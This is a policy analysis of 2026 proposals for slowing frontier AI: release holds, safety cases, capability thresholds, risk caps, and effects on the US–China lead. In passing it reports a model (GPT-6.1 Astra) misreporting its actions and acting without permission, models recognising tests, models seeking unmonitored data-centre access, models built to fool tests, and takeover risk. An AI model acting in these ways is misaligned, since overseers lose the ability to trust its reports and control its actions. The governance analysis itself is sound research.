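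The larger retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rodriguez attributes such changes to competitive pressure, because each week that a company waits, a rival can release something better and win customers, investors and researchers. As a result, no company wants to stop first, even if all of them think stopping would be safer. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, a pledge that Tech Trenches said the company would never have to keep.

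Then, in the autumn, both companies stopped some work without waiting for rivals. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. Voluntary conditions can therefore work when a company is frightened enough or has just had an embarrassing accident, but they are a poor guide to what it will do in a close race. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei still promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but finds no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that point.

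Karnofsky may also have underestimated how many people would accept something stricter. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. But supporting safety rules in a poll is much easier than supporting an indefinite halt, so these figures don't show that Karnofsky's ideal pause would have been popular.

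### Safety cases and licences before training

A regulator could instead set the condition, for example by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments phase in the requirement. Developers would first give notice of a frontier training run. Later they would submit a case describing the expected capabilities and risks, the security arrangements and the plans for testing, and outside assessors would comment on it. Eventually the regulator would have to approve the run before it could start, much as regulators approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

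Belfield treats permission to release as a separate, later step, when the regulator can test the finished model. Before training there is no model to test, and Belfield acknowledges that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment. The developer therefore has to make its case from earlier models and the strength of its containment. For the same reason, Belfield would use the amount of computation to decide which runs need a case. To enforce the rule, governments could let only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, and auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A slow reply might mean that the chip was busy with an unreported run.

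In 2024, Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year, which made approving each run look manageable. But a developer can stop and resume reinforcement learning at any time, so approving whole runs suits it poorly. A regulator would probably need to approve a series of checkpoints within the training.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 deal with this stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They recommend measuring how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting rates of recognition that would block further work. They also recommend live monitoring that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run before it does harm. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted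 that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader system, in which a model moves from research to staff use and then to outside users, with a safety review before each step. Training takes place without live internet access. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says the requirements slow its releases, and it has given up at least one launch, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement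 learning, so the decision restricted release but not development.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's plan for safety cases might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully carried it out. The plan's weak point is that OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it. Licensing would let an outsider refuse permission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027. The body could at least give them a common standard, but it might find it hard to halt one of its own founders.

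Some conditions are much easier to check before a training run than others. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their model weights against theft by foreign governments before training more powerful models. Testers can check this beforehand by attacking the company's computers, without having to predict what the next model can do. He thinks commonsense measures of this kind might win 70 or more votes in the Senate, where overriding a presidential veto takes 67.

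A strict security standard could stop every frontier developer. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by leading states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A law requiring the fifth level would therefore have halted all frontier developers at that time. The companies have improved their security since then, but they had many weaknesses to fix. Business Today reports that Anthropic alone has recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

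### Capability thresholds

Amodei's fifth principle would apply stricter conditions as models become more capable. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model above a certain capability threshold unless its safety had improved to match. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds set by an expert agency to limits on computing power. He mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, but does not propose specific thresholds.

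Without specific thresholds, nobody can estimate how much the principle would slow development. In the monitoring example, the agency would have to decide how capable a model must be before the 95% standard applies, and whether a more capable one needs 99%. To do that, it would need reliable scales for capability and safety, neither of which exists yet, and a reason for requiring a particular level of safety at each level of capability.

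Karnofsky uses "tripwires" to mean capabilities that should trigger strong safeguards. To define the threshold for each tripwire, he suggests pairing it with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in principle. For example, testers might check whether a model could help an amateur build a weapon of mass destruction by seeing whether it can guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and most developers use easier ones. If a model fails an easy test, that gives real reassurance that it hasn't crossed the threshold. Once models pass the easy tests, only something close to the limit eval can show whether they have crossed it.

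OpenAI proposed a different scale on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. It wants shared industry standards under which developers must show adequate safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. To measure capability, it would combine other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* units, in which the model gave the unit that actually came next a probability *p*ᵢ,

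perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct next unit a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because developers can track it throughout pretraining and predict it fairly well from smaller runs. They could therefore anticipate when a model will reach a threshold and prepare safeguards in time. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

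But perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their perplexity figures, partly because they divide text into different units, and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at AI research while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its own figures over time, but outsiders can't verify them because the company calculates them with internal code.

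OpenAI would base the conditions for crossing the first threshold on whether people can monitor the model. This is sensible because most other safeguards depend on somebody noticing what a model does. The company also wants to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people couldn't understand it. Altman would let this limit rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. The proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. Amodei's principle is clear about who would enforce it, but there is nothing yet to measure.

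A rule can also set a condition on an activity without using a numerical threshold. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This condition leaves out who decides what is safe, so almost everyone can agree with it.

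### Shifting research when a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (by Fist, Khan and colleagues) that the government first specify the points at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passes one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or brings the benefits of existing AI to more people. The government would not block the company's model for passing the threshold.

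This avoids the indefinite halt in the monitoring example. A company whose safety work had stalled could keep using its chips and staff, and would have more of both working on the safety problem. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, even think that good preparation might let AI become more capable and spread more widely than it does now while the risks stay under control. But incentives might not be enough if automated research gave a company a large lead over its rivals, because the government would have to offer a great deal to persuade it to do something else.

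The plan comes from people who are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, so they want any measure to do little harm if automated AI research turns out to be safe. They also want it to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI or creating a regulatory apparatus that is easy to misuse. Finally, it should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, a criterion the voluntary scaling policies failed badly.

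The government cannot currently tell when a company has crossed such a threshold, because most of the relevant information stays inside the companies. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, but they would leave this voluntary and reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. That seems awkward for a plan triggered by the level of automation. Two bills they discuss would help somewhat. The FRONTIER Act would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models, including any that had shown, unprompted, the ability to substantially speed up or automate AI research.

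### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project regards capability scores, compute shares and waiting periods as imperfect proxies for risk. It would prefer to regulate risk directly, for example with a rule that each company must create less than 1% existential risk per month. Existential risk here mainly means the chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity, possibly causing human extinction.

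The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access to each frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a specific future period, because nobody can correct the rule after an irreversible failure. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company whose average exceeded the cap could reduce its risk by withdrawing a misbehaving model from staff use, improving its monitoring, switching to a less efficient but safer design, or delaying its next training run. A company with a strong safety case could continue at full speed.

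To choose the cap, the group starts from what the United States could achieve alone if China did not regulate adequately. It gives an example with made-up estimates. At full speed, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China take the lead. Spread over three companies, that comes to roughly 1% per company per month. The arithmetic works if the period stays at 18 months and the monthly risks are independent:

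1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

However, the regulation is meant to lengthen the period. If it lasted 30 months and every company used its full allowance, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. A monthly cap limits how fast risk builds up but not the total, so the regulator would have to lower the cap as the slowdown grew longer. The group expects to adjust the cap as evidence comes in and would relax it if China sped up.

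The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high and compares it with aviation. The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Converted to an hourly rate, 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. The comparison shows how much risk the proposal accepts, but aviation is less useful as a model for measuring that risk. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they fail and draw on records of a vast number of flights, whereas nobody has records of AI takeovers. Keeping the risk to even 1% could be hard when models are changing quickly. Companies might need plans for what to do if a training run produces a much more capable model than expected, or if a model is caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre. They might also need managers whom the assessors trust to follow those plans.

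The AI Futures Project acknowledges the cap's weaknesses. The cap depends on competent assessors who can quantify the risk accurately, but METR's existing risk report, which the group cites as a precedent, gives no numerical estimate. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A definition based on a late event, such as a billion deaths, might apply only when governments could no longer act. One based on an earlier event, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, is more useful but still vague.

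Companies would press assessors for lower risk estimates, and averaging the estimates could increase that pressure. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.4% and 10%, the average is 3.5%, and the company fails because of one person's judgement. It would then have a strong reason to get that assessor replaced. A government could also choose pessimistic assessors to punish a company it disliked, and the company could not prove bias because the estimates are a matter of judgement.

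A monthly estimate can also miss delayed and indirect effects. A company could keep its risk low this month while neglecting alignment research that would bring benefits in several years. Its progress might also help competitors who steal or distil its models, and an assessor would struggle to include that in the company's own figure. The group worries that a badly run cap could displace simpler rules that are harder to game, so it would start with those rules and add the cap once the government had competent assessors and some practice in using them.

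## Whether delaying release slows capability improvement

Suppose a law makes developers hold every new model for *d* months before release and changes nothing else. Let *I*(*t*) be the capability of the best model inside the companies at time *t*, and *P*(*t*) the capability of the best model the public can use. Then

*P*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *d*)

The public gets the same improvement at the same rate, *d* months later. A pacing rule changes *I* itself.

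The table compares a six-month hold on release with a pacing rule that halves the rate at which internal models improve but lets companies release each model immediately. On a hypothetical index, internal and public models are both at 100 when the law takes effect, and internal models then gain one point a month under the hold and half a point a month under the pacing rule.

| Months after the rule starts | No rule | Six-month hold: internal | Six-month hold: public | Half-speed pacing: internal and public |
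|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 106 | 100 | 103 |
| 12 | 112 | 112 | 106 | 106 |
| 24 | 124 | 124 | 118 | 112 |
| 60 | 160 | 160 | 154 | 130 |

For the first six months of the hold, progress appears to stop because the public gets no better model, but the companies keep improving theirs in-house. After a year, the public has a 106-point model under either rule, but under the hold the companies also have a 112-point model in-house. After five years, the public's model is still only six points lower under the hold than it would be with no rule, but thirty points lower under the pacing rule.

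A six-month hold keeps the public six points behind only while internal progress stays at one point a month. If internal progress doubled to two points a month, the same hold would leave the public twelve points behind, and they would learn of the acceleration six months late.

The formula also assumes that a developer works on its next model while the last one waits for release. If a company took six months to build a model and then did nothing during a six-month hold, its cycle would double to twelve months and its rate of improvement would halve. Frontier developers don't work like that, as Anthropic's heavy in-house use of its unreleased Model 2 shows. A company that already waits two months before release would wait only four months longer under a six-month minimum. The 30-to-60-day review in the American AI Security Act might not delay such a company at all, if the review could run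 during the existing wait.

### What flows back from customers to research

A developer's research depends on its customers, most obviously because they pay for many of the chips. If a six-month hold cut a company's research compute by 10%, research would slow by about 5% under the square-root rule in Gan's model (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). The cut could easily be smaller, because the company would keep selling its older models and could do research during the hold on the chips it had set aside to serve the new one.

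Some evidence suggests that income and capability are only loosely related in the short run. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet China's best models are only about six months behind. But Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, so this doesn't show that OpenAI could lose most of its income and keep improving as fast.

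Customers also produce training data, which the AI Futures Project would bar companies subject to its compute limits from using. The group doesn't estimate the data's value, but companies make an effort to collect it. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi harvested customers' coding sessions, and that some unofficial resellers of access to Claude sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. A hold on release would delay a developer's collection of this data from each new model, which should slow the developer slightly.

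Delaying a release delays outsiders' reports of faults that the developer missed. It is less clear how much this slows capability improvement, which depends partly on the fault. A report that a model loses track of long tasks helps the developer build a better one, but a report that it assists hackers may lead only to a new filter. Staff who use the model every day will also find some of the same faults.

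Rivals also learn from a release what is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Delaying release would delay such imitation, so it could slow the rest of the industry even if the leader carried on as before. It might also relieve some of the political pressure against slowing development. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But companies that can't see each other's best models may assume their rivals are ahead and hurry.

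Most of this feedback means that a release rule slows research a little, but there is little evidence of a large effect. The best evidence comes from China in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. He says the period "genuinely slowed things down". He could mean launches, research or both. The companies also faced a year of uncertainty about the rules, which a fixed hold would not cause. Still, a young company that needs a launch to attract customers and investors would probably lose more from a hold than OpenAI would. Chinese approval has since become closer to registration, though companies still spend many staff hours on tests, mostly of political and social content.

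### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in the autumn of 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved less honest than its predecessor, shows that blocking a release need not stop much development. OpenAI gave up some revenue, customer data and outside reports of faults, but it reportedly kept the base model, the product of the expensive pretraining run, for further training. By the end of November it had GPT-6.2 Astra, though it isn't clear whether this model uses the same base model.

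Cancelling a release also affects the public differently from holding it. Suppose a company shelves the 103-point model on the index above but releases its 106-point model on schedule. The public stays at 100 points for six months, then gets the 106-point model and is no further behind than if both had been released.

OpenAI may still have lost some time. Fixing a dishonest model uses researchers and chips that could have gone to the next model, and a company that keeps failing its own safety tests might change how it trains its models. How much time OpenAI lost is unclear from this case, because it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that pause could have caused any slowdown that followed.

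### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders know only roughly how far internal models are ahead of released ones. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, and guesses that the American lead is therefore about two months longer than the gap between release dates. If two months is roughly the present gap between internal and released models, a rule that added a six-month hold would increase it to eight.

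A wider gap between internal and released models has several dangers. Staff at a few companies would work with tools that nobody else could use or study, while governments, schools and employers prepared for models that were already out of date. The internal models would be more attractive to thieves because they would be further ahead of anything on sale. If one of them caused harm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victims would never have had a chance to test against it.

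The rule could also make the gap longer than the hold itself. If release requires a costly approval and internal use does not, a developer has a reason to keep more of its models in-house. It might use its best model for research and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. This would be most tempting when models were very good at AI research, because the developer could then gain more from using a model than from selling it.

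The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would let officials see the gap but would not narrow it. According to Fist and colleagues, the act would require a developer's public safety framework to explain how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to use a model internally. The developer would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and say whether it involved internal use.

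The AI Futures Project proposes a nine-month wait before a model can be used in AI research. Even if a release rule also kept the model from customers for six months, they would get it three months before the researchers, with both periods counted from the end of training.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Release delays also affect companies that learn from other companies' models. The Chinese ones matter most in this debate, because a common objection to slowing American AI is that China would take the lead.

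Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to fourteen, based on scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index. NDTV reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese models with published weights four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 matches the best American models, but a joint US–UK government assessment found it about six months behind in hacking ability, according to CFR's *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition*. By November the gap may have been widening, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could grow to nine months.

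The present lag is therefore fairly well established, at least for public models. ChinaTalk's estimate of the true American lead is about nine months, which includes two extra months for unreleased models.

ChinaTalk's analysis of late 2026 estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had no American models to learn from. Nobody can observe this lag, so it has to be calculated, and ChinaTalk relies mainly on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch observes.

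The lead estimated from compute depends heavily on the ratio used. IFP's ratio of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* puts the American advantage at only five times, which by the same rule would give a lead of about 7.5 months and leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. IFP's ratio is probably the better one because it compares leading companies, while the smaller one counts all the chips in each country, including those that do other work. Even so, the estimate should have wide error bars.

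The distillation step is weaker still. ChinaTalk says that IFP calibrated it against scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, describes one experiment of this kind, in which a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The gain is large, but a small model's mathematics score is weak evidence of how many months distillation saves a whole industry. The same article quotes Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation, but this isn't independent support because Khan has co-written IFP's work on pacing.

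The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It does not show how it reached either figure. The first agrees with the measurements above, and the second is best treated as the judgement of professional AI forecasters.

A lead of half a year and a catch-up time of a full year can both be right. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is a forecast. If the United States halted, Chinese companies could still copy existing American models, but they would have no newer ones to follow. IFP's figure of 13 months is an estimate of something else, how far behind China would be if it had only its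 own compute and no American models to distil. It is close to the AI Futures Project's figure of a year, but the two measure different things, so the similarity doesn't confirm either.

### What a release delay does to the American lead

ChinaTalk argues that a release delay would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. If distillation and similar methods save Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold their models back for six months, Chinese companies would have to learn from models about six months older. The gap between the best public American and Chinese models might then barely change.

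That depends on how much a delay in the United States also delays China. The table shows the effect of a six-month hold in the United States alone, starting from a public lead of seven months and an internal lead of nine months.

| Share of the hold that passes through to China | American public lead | American internal lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| Half | 4 months | 12 months |
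| All | 7 months | 15 months |

The internal lead doesn't shrink in any of these cases, so the objection that China will win is weak against a release rule. That lead could shrink only if the hold also slowed American research by reducing revenue or data. The public lead is less secure. If copying American models speeds China up by about 6.5 months in total, a hold longer than that wouldn't slow China any further, and each extra month would shorten the American public lead by a month. Once the hold reached about 13 or 14 months, the best public model would be Chinese.

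The delays at Chinese companies in late 2026 are the closest thing to a test of how much of a release delay would pass through to them, because Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to restrict the data these companies distill from their models, which a release delay would also withhold. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of such safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This suggests that a good share of a release delay would pass through. But new American limits on overseas computing took effect in the same month and could delay the model further. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*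 (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the fight against distillation to affect updates to existing models soon, and the limits on computing to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

There are also good reasons to expect that a hold on American releases would delay Chinese companies by less than the length of the hold. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, because distillation is only one way to benefit from following a leader. A Chinese company can also buy older training data and practice environments cheaply, steal secrets, or hear about a promising method from a researcher, none of which depends on a launch. Older American models would also remain available to copy during a hold.

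Some people doubt that distillation matters so much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The developer also thinks Chinese experts could write similar data themselves, at greater cost. On this view, a hold would make Chinese progress more expensive but might not slow it much. A hold would have less effect on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because its founder told staff in July that the company would not use distillation. Hindustan Times reports that he accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which counts against the view that distillation hardly matters.

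How much delaying release slows improvement probably differs by skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged", with large gains where a company lacks a full training process of its own. Chinese companies seem to copy coding ability most. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million of 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax, which focused on agentic coding. Coding ability is also hard to protect, because a developer who uses Claude to write software has to see the code and Claude's actions, even if Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning. Delaying release would therefore limit Chinese companies' copying of coding ability more than safeguards can, and coding is the skill that matters most for automated AI research.

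Holds and safeguards against distillation partly substitute for each other, though. If Anthropic and OpenAI ended distillation, Chinese companies would fall further behind at first, but a later hold would slow them only a little more. America's lead in publicly released models would then shrink by nearly the full length of the hold.

### What slower American research does to the lead

A pacing rule also puts the internal lead at risk. ChinaTalk expects that limits on compute, or on the use of AI in research, would erase a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it. It argues that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute would shrink the lead less than one might expect.

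IFP's figures allow a rough check of ChinaTalk's conclusion. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, American companies that gave up half of their compute would eventually lose about three months of a 13-month lead. If they gave up nine-tenths, as cutting the research share from 50% to 5% would require, they would lose nearly eleven months and keep about two. These figures support ChinaTalk's conclusion for moderate limits but make it doubtful for severe ones, unless China also slows because it has less to copy. This estimate assumes that the past relation between compute and time would hold during a slowdown, which is far from certain.

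The AI Futures Project's estimates seem more favorable to pacing. The middle of its range is a six-month American lead. If China would need a year to cover those six months of progress on its own, it would be moving at half the present American speed, and the United States could slow to half speed and keep its lead. If the lead were eight months and China still needed a year to cover it, China would be moving at two-thirds of the present American speed, and the United States would gradually lose ground at half speed. The group is more cautious, saying that pacing by one country can gain "at most a year or so". It would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

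Poor security strengthens the case for slowing down. The group thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if one of them raced to build a superhuman model, China might steal it soon afterwards. If companies slowed their research and rushed to improve security, they might have a larger lead over China when it mattered. A release hold gives them the same time to improve security, but their internal models keep improving, so there is more to steal in the meantime.

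Amodei writes in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI describes talking to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before any pacing. When asked how large it would have to be, none of them had a clear answer. Qian suspects that their position comes more from anxiety than from measurement, in which case better estimates of the lead will not settle the argument.

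## Whether the two kinds of rule differ in kind

A hold on release gives the public the same progress later, while a pacing rule changes the rate of progress. That looks like a difference in kind, though a critic could answer that both rules simply make AI companies more careful, one more gently than the other. One test is whether lawmakers could turn one rule into the other just by making it stricter. A 5% tax becomes a 50% tax if they keep raising it, so those two differ only in degree. An annual car inspection never becomes a speed limit, however strict it gets, and release rules seem to differ from pacing rules in the same way.

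The case for a difference in kind has four premises:

1. A release rule restricts release, and a pacing rule restricts development.
2. A developer complies with a release rule by passing a test, and with a pacing rule by waiting or holding back.
3. A legislature can pass either rule without the other.
4. A release rule helps people learn about the harms of using a model, and a pacing rule gives safety research more time.

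### Release and development

ChinaTalk accepts the first premise. It says holding models back longer before release isn't pacing, because capabilities keep growing at the same rate. The AI Futures Project seems to disagree, because its classification of pacing proposals lists public model deployments as a possible target, alongside compute, AI researchers and the use of AI in AI research.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks. The AI Futures Project defines pacing by when companies develop models of a given capability, so a limit on deployment counts as pacing only if it changes that date. It could delay development by reducing a company's income or customer data, though probably not by much for a large American company. None of the group's four main options limits deployment, and one of them, which reserves at least 70% of compute for outside customers, would probably make companies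 serve customers more.

A hold on American releases wouldn't slow American development, but it could slow Chinese companies, which learn from released American models. The same law would then both restrict release and slow development. The premise that release rules don't slow development still holds if "development" means development of the most capable models, because slowing companies that trail the leaders doesn't delay those models.

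### Passing a test and waiting

Some people who want AI stopped dispute the second premise, as do some who want it left alone. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that the purpose of safety tests must be to stop companies from building models that fail. If nobody knows how to build a model that passes, requiring the test amounts to a ban. He thinks this is roughly the case now, because no set of tests could show that a model will not "go rogue", and developers can design a model to fool any particular test.

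However, a release test that nobody can pass bans only release. The developer would lose income but could keep training models and using them in-house. Krueger's point is much stronger against a test that developers must pass before training or internal use. If nobody can pass that test for ten years, development stops for ten years. But a developer can end that ban early by finding out how to pass, whereas a fixed ten-year pause would stay in force even if the developer had a perfect safety case. A commenter on Krueger's essay argues that testing gives companies a reason to improve safety, and that steadily stricter standards are probably the best way to stop AI if the evidence shows it to be unsafe.

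Lawmakers can also write a testing requirement so that it cannot become a ban. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute points out that the requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

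When Krueger calls stopping "easier", he means easier as a way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, leaving politics aside. His main claim is about treaties. Under a treaty that allowed some AI work, the United States and China would have to agree on which computations were safe, and each would prefer tests that favoured its own models. Either could also leave the treaty and start forbidden work within days, using chips it already had. If they had dismantled the supply chain for AI chips instead, a country that cheated would need years to rebuild it. This is a good argument that a halt is easier to enforce than a safety standard, but it depends on the second premise, since it works only if complying with a halt and meeting a standard are different things.

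The other side objects that tests take time even when every model passes. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks compared a testing agency to the offices where Americans get their driving licences, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A queue before release wouldn't slow development much, but a queue before internal use could. A safety review that kept a new model out of research for 90 days would slow development as much as a 90-day waiting period. But an agency can shorten a queue by hiring more testers, which wouldn't shorten a fixed waiting period.

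### Rules that fit both descriptions

Conditional development rules restrict development, as pacing rules do, but developers comply with them by meeting a safety condition, as they do with release rules. The AI Futures Project counts its cap on monthly risk as a pacing rule, but the cap would not qualify if pacing rules were defined as those that apply regardless of test results.

This shows that the first two premises describe separate differences, like the rows and columns of the table that sorts the rules. It doesn't refute the argument, because not every rule has to be one kind or the other. People conflate the two differences when they contrast "testing" with "pacing".

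Even among rules on development, it matters whether a rule depends on a safety result. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that a rule on compute shares fixes the dates of progress but leaves the risk uncertain, while a cap on risk does the reverse. In the paper's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, regulators set both rules to delay progress by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected. If it is half as productive, the cap's delay grows to 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, to 52. The fixed shares still cause a 12-month delay, but the danger is higher than expected. A government would probably prefer the shares if it worries most about losing its lead over China, and the cap if it worries most about catastrophe.

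The two kinds of rule can have nearly the same effect. For a company waiting 52 months to meet a cap, most of that time would feel like a pause. Whether conditional development differs from pacing in kind or only in degree depends on whether the rules are judged by what companies are promised or by what companies do.

### Whether the rules need the same monitoring

The third premise, that lawmakers can pass one kind of rule without the other, is true, but it doesn't show that the two differ in kind. Lawmakers can pass a 5% tax without passing a 50% one, and those taxes differ only in degree. The premise matters more in practice, because if one kind of rule always led to the other, lawmakers could not choose just one.

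Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that a government needs largely the same infrastructure to slow AI development, steer it towards safer methods or halt it. In the regime he describes, governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips closely, and check that nobody used them for forbidden training. A government that had built all this for one rule could enforce another at little extra cost, which is a reason to doubt that governments could keep the two kinds of rule apart.

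However, slowing, steering and halting all apply to development. Barnett adds that this monitoring is less useful to governments that accept much lower assurance, for example by relying on legal liability or on companies' reports of their own safety results. Many release rules are closer to this low-assurance approach, since an agency can test a model at launch without knowing where any chips are. So the objection is a strong reason not to separate conditional development rules from pacing rules, but a fairly weak reason not to separate release rules from either.

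The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares limits on AI's rate of improvement with limits on nuclear testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. The column argues that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside either, because a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Product launches are much easier to see, which explains why a government might start by regulating release. Embedded evaluators and chip monitoring could weaken the comparison by making self-improvement easier to detect.

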